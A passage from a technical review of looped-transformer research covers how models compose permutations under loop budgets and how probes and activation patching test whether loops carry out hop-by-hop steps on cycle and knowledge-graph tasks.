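| Cards afterwards | BAC | CBA | BCA | ABC |

A serial method applies each shuffle to the previous arrangement, so $n$ shuffles take $n$ steps. Combining neighbouring shuffles first is faster. A swap followed by a rotation reverses the order of the cards, and two reversals cancel, so two rounds are enough to show that these four shuffles leave the cards as they were. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a version in which, after $l$ rounds, every position holds the combined effect of the latest $2^l$ shuffles. As with pointer doubling, 32 shuffles take five rounds.

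With three cards there is an even shorter method. Every shuffle of three cards is a rotation by zero, one or two places, with or without a swap. Two swaps cancel, so the model can count the swaps to see whether one is left over. Each rotation then counts as forwards if an even number of swaps came before it and backwards if an odd number did. In the example, one rotation is backwards and the other forwards, so they cancel too. Attention can do this counting over a whole sequence at once, so the number of rounds does not grow with the sequence's length.

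A group is called solvable if it breaks down into layers of this kind. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) lists $S_4$ as a solvable group with a constant-depth solution. $S_5$, the 120 shuffles of five objects, is not solvable, and neither is $A_5$, the 60 of those shuffles that take an even number of swaps. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, $S_5$ and $A_5$ have no constant-depth solution. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open when training leads transformers to constant-depth shortcuts and when it leads them to serial or pairwise methods.

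### The budget law

Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers on sequences of up to 32 shuffles, mostly with a two-layer block and no positional encodings. They scored every running product, but only after the last loop, so any method that finished within the loop budget could score perfectly. They made the budget proportional to the input length $n$, with a different ratio for each set of $S_4$ models, and measured how many positions the frontier advanced per loop.

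| Loop budget | Speed needed to finish | Measured speed | Share of a 64-item input solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 | 55% |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 | 98% |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 | 19% |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 | 0% |

The models solved the positions in order, at almost exactly the lowest speed that would finish in time. Each row rests on only two to four runs, but a fit over 23 models and eight budget ratios gives the same picture:

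$$v \propto \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.98},$$

where $v$ is the number of positions per loop and $T$ is the loop budget. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent is 0.94 to 1.02. (The last column of the table gives results on inputs twice as long as any in training, with 2.5 times the usual loops. The fast frontiers broke down there.)

Depending on its training, the same architecture on the same task can use two loops for one step or complete four steps in one loop. The model performs one step per loop when it is trained with one loop per item, which is how Fan, Du and colleagues trained their parity models. Kaissis and colleagues trained their parity model in much the same way, so its apparent speed of one bit per loop may result as much from this choice as from looping itself.

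Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training prefers the slowest method that works. To prove this, they would have to find a faster method that is just as easy to learn under the same budget, and they did not search for one.

The law also has limits. On $A_5$, budgets that required 0.5, 1 and 2 positions per loop gave 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90, but a budget that required 4 gave only about 2.5. The team attributes this ceiling to the size of the composition table the model has to know, which covers 60 × 60 pairs of shuffles, compared with 24 × 24 for $S_4$. Parity has a floor instead, as its models covered at least 1 to 1.5 positions per loop however generous the budget, perhaps because attention can combine several bits as easily as one. They therefore finished with loops to spare, which is why leaving out a loop had so little effect.

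Another exception arises when the required speed varies with length. In one schedule, the models got $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 3$ loops, which is 5 loops for 4 items and 8 loops for 32. They therefore had to cover 0.8 positions per loop to finish the short inputs and 4 per loop to finish the long ones. The small $S_4$ models settled at about 2 positions per loop, too slow to finish 32 items. Models of the same size reached 4 per loop when every length required it, so the small models' size did not prevent them from going faster.

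The results under this schedule are the best evidence against pairwise combination. The single-layer construction in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* can combine 32 items in about five loops, so a model that had learned pairwise combination could have finished in time. The $S_4$ models instead learned a serial frontier, which was too slow to finish in time. Learned position codes, which would help a model find the right items to combine, did not change the result.

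### Watching the frontier move

If a model solves one position per loop, its accuracy on a 32-item input should rise in a straight line until loop 32. An $S_5$ model trained with $n$ loops did almost exactly that. The table gives the percentage of correct positions on 32-item inputs.

| Loops at test time | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected at one position per loop | 13 | 25 | 38 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
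| $S_5$, budget $n$ | 13 | 26 | 38 | 51 | 78 | 99 | – |
| $S_4$, logarithmic budget | 38 | 69 | 95 | 97 | 91 | 85 | 78 |

The $S_4$ models in the bottom row had only about eight loops for such inputs in training. Extra loops let them finish the late positions, which is hard to explain if each loop improves the whole answer a little. But their accuracy fell again beyond 16 loops, so they had not learned to hold their answers indefinitely.

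Zhang and colleagues tested the frontier further by patching the state at one position after a given loop. No earlier position changed. This probably follows from the model's design, because a model without position codes can recover the order of its inputs only if attention is restricted in some way, normally to earlier positions. The results at later positions are more informative. Positions the frontier had already passed kept their answers, while those it had not yet reached were affected. The boundary between them moved at the speed the team had already measured from the outputs. When they patched the parts of the block separately, almost all of the effect on other positions came through the first of its two attention layers.

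When the team overwrote finished running products, at least 95 per cent stayed wrong in the $S_4$ and $S_5$ models, but later loops in the best $A_5$ model repaired all but 2 per cent. The loops in that $A_5$ model therefore do more than the serial algorithm requires, since an ordinary serial program would write each result only once.

### Does weight tying favour the serial method?

Zhang and colleagues argue that weight tying steers training towards the serial frontier, because untied transformers learn parallel methods on the same family of tasks. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* found that shallow untied transformers can learn to solve these tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal's untied models needed a depth on $A_5$ that grew with the logarithm of the input length.

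To isolate the effect of tying weights, the team trained models with an effective depth of 12 whose layers cycled through 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 separate sets of weights. One comparison held layer width constant, so models with more sets had more parameters. The other kept the number of parameters constant by using narrower layers in models with more sets. The table gives the percentage of correct positions on 64-item inputs, averaged over three seeds.

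| | 1 set (fully tied) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 (untied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_4$, same width | 21 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| $S_4$, same number of parameters | 21 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| $A_5$, same width | 10 | 23 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| $A_5$, same number of parameters | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the models have the same number of parameters, the fully tied model does better than the untied one on both groups. When they have the same width, the untied model has about ten times as many parameters, and the fully tied model comes last on both groups. A partly tied model does best in every row.

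The paper goes further and calls weight reuse necessary for learning $A_5$. The table supports this only for models with equal numbers of parameters, and in that comparison the untied models also had narrower layers, which may be what kept them from learning it. The text also reports that nine out of nine seeds failed on $A_5$ with three or more sets of weights, but the table has four such configurations with three seeds each, or 12 in total. With so few seeds and such unreliable training on $A_5$, a difference of five points may be chance.

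None of these models did well. Twelve layer evaluations are very few for a serial pass over 64 items, so the test puts any model with a slow frontier at a disadvantage. The table also doesn't show in what order the untied models solved the positions. It supports a modest claim that some reuse of weights helps when parameters are scarce, but not that tying changes the algorithm. (Sesodia and colleagues saw a clearer advantage for looping on their hop task, at equal width and effective depth. After the first 30,000 steps, the training loss of their untied model hardly fell, while it kept falling in the looped models that solved the task.)

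### Learning one composition before many

Long sequences of $A_5$ shuffles are hard to learn from directly. Merrill and Sabharwal had to start training on sequences of two shuffles, then move to four, and so on. They suspect that until a model gets the early positions right, the later ones mostly add noise to the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar curriculum (the order in which training presents problems), but began with sequences of up to four items. This never worked for $S_5$. Small models still couldn't reliably combine even two $S_5$ shuffles after 40,000 training steps, though they learned to do so in about 500 steps for $S_4$ and about 4,000 for $A_5$. The size of the composition table can explain why $S_5$ was harder than $A_5$, since the table has 14,400 entries for $S_5$ and 3,600 for $A_5$. Solvability can't explain it because neither group is solvable.

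Models twice as wide learned to combine two $S_5$ shuffles in 6,500 training steps. In later runs, models of this size trained on pairs alone for 20,000 steps before training on longer sequences. All ten runs learned $S_5$, and each got at least 92 per cent of sequences entirely right when the sequences were twice as long as any in training.

Even for $A_5$, only 8 of 22 runs with $n$ loops learned to chain the shuffles, and the others never got past the second position. The curriculum for chaining $A_5$ and $S_5$ shuffles scored only the first few positions at the start of each stage, then extended the scoring to the right. This may favour a left-to-right method, so the $S_4$ results are better evidence of what training finds without such help.

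Other experiments suggest that the speed limit on $A_5$ does not apply to all looped transformers. *Rotate the Loop* (Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues, 2026) trained looped models on sequences of 128 shuffles, with randomly drawn budgets of up to 32 loops. It replaced the usual linear map between loops, which shrinks each coordinate of the hidden state at its own rate, with one that rotates pairs of coordinates and shrinks them at only two different rates. After 16 loops, accuracy on the last running product was 81 per cent for $A_5$ and 71 per cent for $S_5$, compared with 54 and 40 per cent for the usual map.

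A serial frontier would have to advance eight positions per loop to reach the end in 16 loops, so these models may be combining shuffles in pairs. However, Zemtsov and colleagues describe the score as accuracy on the last product when the earlier ones are already correct, so it may overstate the models' accuracy on whole sequences. They also did not measure a frontier.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports a result closer to the budget law. On $S_5$ strings of length 40, a looped transformer got 68.2 per cent of the strings entirely right with one loop per symbol, but at most 14.4 per cent with one loop per eight symbols. At length 1,000, it got none entirely right even with one loop per symbol.

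### Forcing the steps, and changing the budget later

Free training so often fails on $A_5$ that another approach is to make the task serial, which Zhang and colleagues did by revealing one new item in each loop. This worked for parity, even on strings four times as long as those in training, but failed on every group task. Scoring the running products after each loop did not help. The model has to learn both the composition table and a fixed schedule of one item per loop, but the experiment doesn't show which of these causes the failure.

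Starting from a model that had already learned the task (a warm start) and continuing training with a different budget worked much better, succeeding in all 12 runs.

| Group | Old budget | New budget | Successful runs | Speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_5$ | $n$ | logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| $S_4$ | $n$ | logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| $S_4$ | logarithmic | $n$ | 4 of 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

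The models kept their ability to chain shuffles but changed the number they completed per loop. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the algorithm carries over to the new budget. A more modest explanation is that the models keep the composition table, the hardest part to learn, and relearn the rest. The $S_5$ runs that began with pairs show how much that table alone helps. The speed-up also made the models less reliable at high loop counts. On 32-item inputs, the retrained $A_5$ models reached 76 per cent accuracy with 12 to 16 loops but only 26 per cent with 32.

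To test whether the budget law holds outside their own tasks, the team trained four models on the 32-bit prefix sums introduced by Schwarzschild and colleagues. With $n$ loops, two of the models solved 64-bit strings perfectly and 128-bit strings almost perfectly, and their frontier moved at a constant speed. The other two failed at 64 bits. At 256 bits, all four got every string wrong.

With the logarithmic budget, no model could handle strings longer than those in training. This budget allows 12 loops for a 512-bit string, so the frontier would have to cover about 43 positions per loop.

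Convolutional networks trained on the same data do solve 512-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distant positions can interfere with the frontier under attention but not under convolution. Labovich's looped transformers fit this explanation, since they solved 512-bit strings when each position could attend only to a narrow window.

### Using written reasoning as the target

Revealing the input one item per loop failed on the group tasks, but researchers have had more success when they keep the whole input visible and use written reasoning to train the intermediate states. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, assign one round of a written solution to each loop. For the problem 3 × 2 + 6 ÷ 3, the targets are:

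| Loop | Target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 6 ÷ 3 = |
| 2 | 6 + 2 = |
| 3 | 8 |

A separate output layer decodes the hidden state after every loop, producing all of that loop's tokens in parallel. The training loss adds the errors in these outputs to the error in the final answer. A three-layer block trained this way learned arithmetic, edit distance (the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another), and the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. For edit distance, each loop outputs a row of a table. For the longest increasing subsequence, each loop has to process ten numbers, and the result for each number may depend on the result for the one before. Yu and colleagues chose ten to fit their data format, so one loop in this task corresponds by design to ten steps of the usual algorithm.

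They trained on expressions with up to 15 operators and tested on up to 25, with similar extensions for the other tasks. Plain looped models did much better on the longer problems than an ordinary transformer that writes out its reasoning, and models with aligned loops did better still. More than 90 per cent of the tokens in the aligned models' intermediate rounds were correct, which was accurate enough for the rounds to serve as training data for the ordinary transformer. It then improved greatly on the longer problems.

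This shows that a looped transformer can produce the expected intermediate results at the right loops. But a separate output layer could decode each round's correct result from states that the later loops use in some other way, as with the hints that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova studied. Patching a round's result from one run into another would show whether the next loop uses it to compute the next round.

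Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, spread the steps across positions instead of loops. They looped an entire pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. Between the question and the answer they placed 150 blank positions, divided into six blocks of 25. Six loops update all the blocks together, after which the model's output layer should decode each block as the corresponding step of a written solution. The model writes its answer from the final states at these positions.

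This model scored 70.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same language model trained to write out its reasoning scored 71.5 per cent, but its reasoning phase took more than twice as long. The team also varied what they scored during training besides the answer, and when they scored it.

| Additional training target | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Steps, scored loop by loop | 68.2% |
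| Steps, scored after the last loop | 70.0% |
| Steps, scored loop by loop through a separate decoder | 69.9% |
| Steps, scored after the last loop through a separate decoder | 68.4% |

Step supervision raises accuracy by five to seven points. Tying the steps to particular loops has no consistent benefit, since it lowers accuracy by 1.8 points in one setup and raises it by 1.5 in the other. Neither difference exceeds twice the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.9 points for the default model.

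Step supervision also makes it easier for the output layer to decode the written solution from the model's states. After the last loop, the output layer's first choice matched the written solution at 70.9 per cent of token positions, compared with 9.4 per cent when training scored only the answer. The looped model trained only on answers could therefore get a fair number of them right without its output layer being able to decode the solution steps from its states.

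Fan, Svete and Lee trained a separate model for each number of loops, and also ran the six-loop model for fewer or more loops than in training.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with this number | – | 14.6% | 23.2% | 52.6% | 68.1% | 70.0% | – |
| Trained with six, run with this number | 22.7% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 63.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

The six-loop model scored 40.0 per cent when stopped after two loops (second row), while the model trained with two loops scored only 14.6 per cent (first row). Better weights for two loops therefore exist, but training with two loops did not find them. The low scores in the first row reflect the difficulty of training with few loops. They do not show that the problems need at least five loops, and they are weak evidence of how many steps a loop can perform.

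The gradual decline in the second row could mean that short problems finish in early loops, or that every answer improves a little in each loop. Breaking down the results by the number of steps in the solution would help distinguish these explanations. A one-billion-parameter version in *SwiftLoop* (2026) lost much less accuracy with fewer loops, scoring 56.6 per cent on GSM8K with three loops and 59.3 per cent with six. If each loop carried out only one written step, three loops should have been too few for every problem with four or more steps.

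## Probes and interventions on models that walk a permutation

Step supervision makes a looped transformer produce intermediate results. Researchers have to look inside a model trained only on final answers to find out whether it produces them too, and this is easiest when they can work out every intermediate result in advance. Two studies from September and October 2026 use a task that allows this, in which the model must name the node reached by following arrows a given number of times from a starting node. Each node has one arrow out and one arrow in, so the arrows form a permutation, which in most of these experiments is a single cycle.

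The pointer-doubling example used the ten-node cycle 0 → 3 → 7 → 1 → 9 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 0. A six-hop walk from 0 passes through 3, 7, 1, 9 and 4 and ends at 6. A model that makes one hop per loop should have node 7 in its hidden state after loop 2. This claim has weak, stronger and very strong versions, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim about node 7 | Test | Result that supports it |
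|---|---|---|
| It is decodable | A probe with a control | The probe finds 7 on unseen cycles and the control probe does not |
| The model uses it | A patch from another run | The answer changes |
| The model uses it as the algorithm prescribes | A patch from a run on a different cycle | The model continues from the copied node along its own arrows |

### What a probe can show

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear probe to read parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model, and it reached 97.2 per cent accuracy. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. It still reached 71.2 per cent, because it could memorise which label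 went with which word.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real labels and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the vectors contain.

Even a selective probe can find a quantity that the model doesn't need. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small untied transformers on strings of balanced brackets such as ([{}]). The right closing bracket depends only on the most recent bracket still open, so a model can choose it without computing the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

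On the harder versions of the task, linear probes explained 71 to 89 per cent of the variance in depth. But when Sharma and colleagues removed the direction the depth probe used, accuracy on brackets far from their partners did not fall. Cutting the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for a random link.

The decodable quantities may still play a part elsewhere in the network. In another experiment, the team removed directions found by probes from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights, and the share of attention on the right bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. The probes read the state after the last layer, when the lookup is already over. The main experiment seems to remove directions there, which can only show that the output layer doesn't need them, and the model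 may still have needed them earlier.

### What a patch can show

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the most demanding test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think it adds the first two and then the third. We run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the state that should hold the first sum with the corresponding state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If we are right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

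The 12 is informative because it differs from the answers to both original problems, 6 and 15. An output of 15 could mean that the patch had simply carried over the other run's finished answer. In general, for an algorithm $C$ with an intermediate value $S$, and a network $N$ that should store this value at location $L$, the test requires

$$N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for every pair of inputs $a$ and $a'$. The left side is the network's output on $a$ after a patch at $L$ from its run on $a'$. The right side is the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

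The choice of donor, the run that supplies the copied state, strongly affects what a patch can show. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a patch can reveal only the parts of the network that deal with the difference between the two inputs. On the cycle task, the donor can differ from the receiving run in its starting node or in its arrows. Suppose the second cycle is 0 → 5 → 1 → 8 → 3 → 6 → 9 → 2 → 7 → 4 → 0, and the patch takes place after two loops of a six-hop walk.

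| Run | Start | Node after two hops | Its own answer | Expected answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 0 | 7 | 6 | – |
| Donor with the same cycle | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor with the second cycle | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

When the donor and receiver share a cycle, the receiver would be expected to give the donor's answer whether the copied state held the donor's starting node, its current node or its finished answer. With the second cycle, the receiver has to start at node 1 and follow its own arrows for four hops, through 9, 4 and 6 to 2. This second patch corresponds to the 12 in the addition example.

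A failed patch is harder to interpret. Copying a correct state into a faulty run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying a faulty state into a correct run tests whether the correct state is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If a model keeps the current node at two positions and needs only one of them, overwriting only one copy leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model uses the node. A successful patch doesn't identify the whole mechanism either. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that it supports a claim about the effect of that change on the inputs tested.

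### Looped and untied models on 16-node cycles

Sesodia and colleagues trained looped and untied models on cycles of 16 nodes. Each prompt lists the arrows of a new random cycle in shuffled order, then asks which node is a given number of hops, from 1 to 15, from a starting node. Training began with single hops and gradually extended to 15. The researchers scored only the output after the last layer, so training did not specify in which loop an intermediate node should appear.

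A run counted as successful if it reached at least 80 per cent accuracy for every number of hops. The table compares a four-layer block looped eight times with an untied 32-layer model.

| Learning rate | Looped model | Untied model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The untied model can therefore learn the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates. Effective depth alone doesn't explain the looped model's advantage at the highest rate. Among models with an effective depth of 32, those that looped a block 4, 8 or 16 times succeeded at that rate in at least four of five runs, while the one that looped a 16-layer block twice never succeeded.

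Besides weight tying, the looped models differed from the others in having loop embeddings and in starting with the output weights of their attention and MLP parts at zero. Without loop embeddings, three of four looped runs still succeeded. The team did not test the zero initialisation separately, so it may account for part of the looped models' advantage.

Counting 5 of 5 runs as successes also overstates the result. During training, the team scored the last of five questions in each prompt, where a model could sometimes copy an earlier answer. On the first question, where copying is impossible, one of the five looped runs at the highest rate answered only 65 per cent of four-hop queries correctly. On cycles of 32 nodes, one looped run learned walks of up to six hops, another learned only one-hop walks, and the third learned none. All three untied runs learned only one-hop walks.

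### Where the hops become decodable

To find the intermediate nodes, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the position just before the answer, using a separate probe for each hop after each layer evaluation. They called a node decodable if its probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

This control is easier to beat than Hewitt and Liang's. Shuffled labels follow no rule that a probe could memorise, so subtracting the control's score mostly corrects for lucky guesses. But memorisation is less of a risk here because each prompt has a new cycle and the main experiments tested the probes on unseen prompts. Probes on an untrained model also did no better than chance.

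The next table compares three looped and three untied runs, all with a learning rate of 0.0003. It gives the layer evaluation, out of 32, at which each node of a four-hop walk first became decodable.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 loops | 7–8 | 10–13 | 12–20 | 16–24 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 17–26 | 25–28 | 29–32 | 30–31 |

In the looped model, the first node became decodable after two loops, and each further node usually took one or two more. In the untied model, nearly all the nodes became decodable in the last eight layers, and in one run the answer became decodable before the node that precedes it. The probes read only one position, so the untied model may have done the earlier work at other positions. For example, it could have combined arrows at the positions that list them and transferred the result at the end.

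Nodes can become decodable in sequence across the layers without weight tying. When the team also scored the outputs of layers 8, 16 and 24 of the untied model, two of five runs succeeded at the highest learning rate. In one of them, the four nodes became decodable at layers 10, 17, 22 and 24. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer also performed one step per layer, with separate weights for each layer.

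The team then varied the loop budget and looked at walks of eight hops.

| Model | What the probes found on eight-hop walks |
|---|---|
| 2 layers × 16 loops | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finished by loop 12 |
| 4 layers × 8 loops | About one hop per loop, but two loops for the first hop and later two hops in a single loop |
| 8 layers × 4 loops | Several hops within single loops, finished in loop 4 |

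In the two clear 16-loop runs, no further node appeared in the remaining loops, so these models had learned both to hop and to stop. The model in the third run answered 99 per cent of the eight-hop queries correctly, although hops 2 to 7 never became decodable.

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that a looped model makes about one hop per loop when its budget allows. But with 16 loops for walks of up to 15 hops, the model has to make about one hop per loop, so this result fits the budget law and is not separate evidence that loops tend to perform single steps. The model could have avoided needing one hop per loop by walking backwards, since 12 hops forwards and 4 hops backwards lead to the same node, but it did not in the run the team checked. On 12-hop queries, probe selectivity was at least 0.92 for every node on the forward route and at most 0.29 for those on the backward route.

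The eight-loop model is harder to explain. To walk 15 hops forwards in eight loops, it would have to cover almost twice as many hops per loop as it did on eight-hop queries. It either adjusts its speed to the length of the walk or takes the shorter route backwards, but the team checked the direction only in the 16-loop model.

Early readout showed the hops less consistently than the probes did. In one eight-loop run, the model's output layer produced the node of hop $t$ after loop $t$, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. It gave almost no probability to nodes the walk had already passed, though probes could still decode them for about two more loops. Only one run per loop budget behaved like this. In the others, the output layer produced only the final answer, so early readout alone would have missed the hops in most of these runs.

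### Moving a walk from one run to another

To test whether the model uses the information the probes detect, Sesodia and colleagues patched the eight-loop model during six-hop walks. The donor and receiver walks followed the same cycle from different starting nodes. The team copied the donor's state into the receiver at both the position before the answer and the answer's first digit, because nodes 10 to 15 take two digits to write.

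In two runs, the receiver always gave the donor's answer if the patch came after loop 2 or later. In a third, the patch had this effect only after loop 6. In a fourth, patching after loop 2 produced the donor's answer 97 per cent of the time, and in a fifth, where the model had not learned the task properly, patching did so 46 to 70 per cent of the time.

The copied states clearly influence the answer. In the run where the transfer was complete only after loop 6, the patch may have copied a finished answer, since a six-hop walk could be over by then. In the runs where loop 2 was enough, though, a model that makes about one hop per loop would still have had most of the walk left, so the copied state must have contained something from which the later loops could reach the donor's answer. That could be either the node the walk had reached or the starting node.

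The patch between different cycles should distinguish these possibilities, but it mostly failed to produce the expected combined answer. In one eight-loop run, the rate of expected answers peaked at 19 per cent, when the patch came after loop 5. In the other four eight-loop runs and all the 16-loop runs, the rate was about 6 per cent or lower, no better than guessing among 16 nodes. The experiments therefore show that the model uses the copied states, but not that it uses the intermediate nodes as the hop-by-hop algorithm prescribes.

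A stepwise model could fail this test for several reasons. The expected answer appears to assume exactly one hop per loop, so a model that was one hop behind after loop 2 would end at a different node. The state might also record where the next arrow is in the prompt instead of which node it starts from, and that location would be useless in a prompt with a different list. Other positions might hold further results from the receiver's own cycle. One could check for the timing problem by also scoring the answers expected from a model one hop ahead or behind.

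### Steering one block to make one hop or two

The other study of this task, *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, examines whether the state entering a loop can determine how many hops the loop makes. The team trained two-layer blocks on ten-node permutations, with walks of up to eight hops and six or eight loops. They scored only the answer after the last loop.

Early readouts differed widely between 12 eight-loop models trained from different random seeds. In five models, the most common readout advanced one node in every measured loop. In two others, it advanced two nodes per loop for four loops and then stayed at the answer. In two more, it jumped seven or eight nodes at once, so the readout gave no sign of a step-by-step walk. Models with the same number of loops can therefore advance at different speeds on this task. Speed can also change within a single model, as in one six-loop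 model whose readout advanced two nodes in each of loops 2 and 3 and one node in each of the last three.

The team took this six-loop model, froze its weights and trained a linear map $J$ to adjust the hidden state before one additional loop:

$$h(t+1) = F(J(h(t))).$$

The map changes each position's vector separately, so only the frozen block $F$ can look up an arrow in the prompt. One learned map made the seventh loop move from the answer to the next node, and another made it move two nodes past the answer.

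On unseen graphs, the one-hop map produced the right node in 99.6 per cent of cases and the two-hop map in 98.2 per cent. So the same weights can make one or two hops in a single loop, depending on the state they receive. Without any map, the seventh loop moved one node further in 48.2 per cent of cases. This model had therefore not reliably learned to stop after six loops, although the paper describes the readouts as eventually settling on the answer.

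The maps seem to select operations that the block has already learned. The evidence comes from applying each map twice, with a loop after each application, in five models with six loops each.

| How the readout normally advances | Two one-hop maps | Two two-hop maps |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes per loop, then one (1 model) | 94% | 68% |
| Two nodes per loop (3 models) | 18–23% | 85–98% |
| Irregularly (1 model) | 83% | 29% |

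The models that normally advance two nodes per loop could repeat two-hop moves but not one-hop moves. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if the map could make the block do anything.

The maps control the model less reliably when they are used repeatedly. In the original model, accuracy with the one-hop map fell to 93.6 per cent after two uses, 56.3 per cent after three and about 10 per cent by the eighth, no better than guessing among ten nodes. Maps trained for repeated use also lost accuracy beyond their training range, though they could still help there. In a separate experiment on eight-node cycles, maps trained on walks of up to 16 loops scored 97.4 per cent over loops 9 to 16 and 35.1 per cent over loops 17 to 32, compared with 12.5 per cent in both ranges without a map.

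These results show what the frozen block can do with a suitably adjusted state. They don't show that the model's own states select hops in the same way, because the map may create states that never arise in normal use. The decay suggests that the adjusted states differ from those the block normally receives.

Supervision during training also affects which hops the maps can select. The team trained five pairs of eight-loop models on eight-hop queries. In each pair, one model was supervised only on the final answer, and the other also had to produce the right node after every loop. They then added a ninth loop, with and without a map.

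| Training | Ninth loop without a map | With a one-hop map | With a two-hop map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer supervision | Stays at the answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Step supervision | Moves to the next node | 100% | 13.2% |

Step supervision produced a block that follows the hop rule and, having no way to stop, continues past its target. Models trained only on final answers kept the answer in place. Final-answer supervision can therefore produce a different operation from the textbook algorithm's, even on a task with an obvious repeated step.

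### Where attention looks

A hop is a lookup, so whether the model takes one hop or two may depend on which positions its attention heads read. A head first computes a pattern, the weights that determine which positions it reads, and then fetches the values at those positions. Patching only the pattern changes where the head reads, while patching the head's output also copies in the values it fetched in the other run.

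Suppose the first run is at node C, and C's arrow leads to D. In the receiving run, the current node is A, A's arrow leads to B, and C's arrow leads to E. Patching in the first run's attention pattern should make the receiving head read C's arrow in the receiving run's graph and give E. Patching in the head's output instead should give D.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* tested this in three models, during an extra loop with the one-hop map. Among pairs the models got right before the patch, pattern patches gave E in 77.8 per cent of cases and output patches gave D in 80.9 per cent. The pattern result is close to what the failed patch between different cycles was meant to show, since the model combines a location from one run with an arrow from another. However, corresponding arrows were at matching positions in the two prompts, so a copied location still pointed to the right place.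 The test also covers only a single hop in a steered loop, not a whole walk.

Patterns also accounted for much of the choice between one hop and two. Copying the second layer's patterns from a two-hop run into a one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent. Copying them in the other direction raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5 to 78.5 per cent. About a fifth to a third of the answers did not switch, so patterns do not fully explain the choice.

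The team selected the three models, rather than sampling them at random, because their readouts advanced by both one and two nodes, which made it more likely that each block could do both. The team also found related effects in a fine-tuned Ouro model, but did not trace how a model's unsteered states determine the number of hops from one loop to the next.

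## Correct answers without the expected intermediate states

In the cycle experiments, the prompt lists every arrow, so each hop is a lookup in the prompt. Language models often have to look facts up in their own weights instead. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", for example, a model has to recall two facts that aren't in the prompt. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on an artificial version of this problem.

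### Chains of stored facts

The facts form a knowledge graph, in which named relations lead from one entity to another. A query gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model must name the entity at the end of the chain. The model is trained on all the single facts and many chains, but scored only on the final entity.

In the first version of the graph, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues then replaced states in a 60-hop run with states from an unrelated run, one position at a time. Only changes near the end of the list had much effect on the answer. In this graph, the last few relations often determined the answer wherever the chain began, and they concluded that the models had learned this shortcut.

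The patches alone don't prove that the model uses a shortcut. If the last few relations lead to the same entity from almost anywhere, an early change won't affect the final answer even in a model that follows every hop. Removing the shortcut gave better evidence. In a new graph of 200 entities and 10 relations, each relation is a permutation, so it never takes two different entities to the same one, and every relation in the list matters. Models with eight loops had learned 40-hop chains in the first graph but got no further than 16 hops in training on this one.

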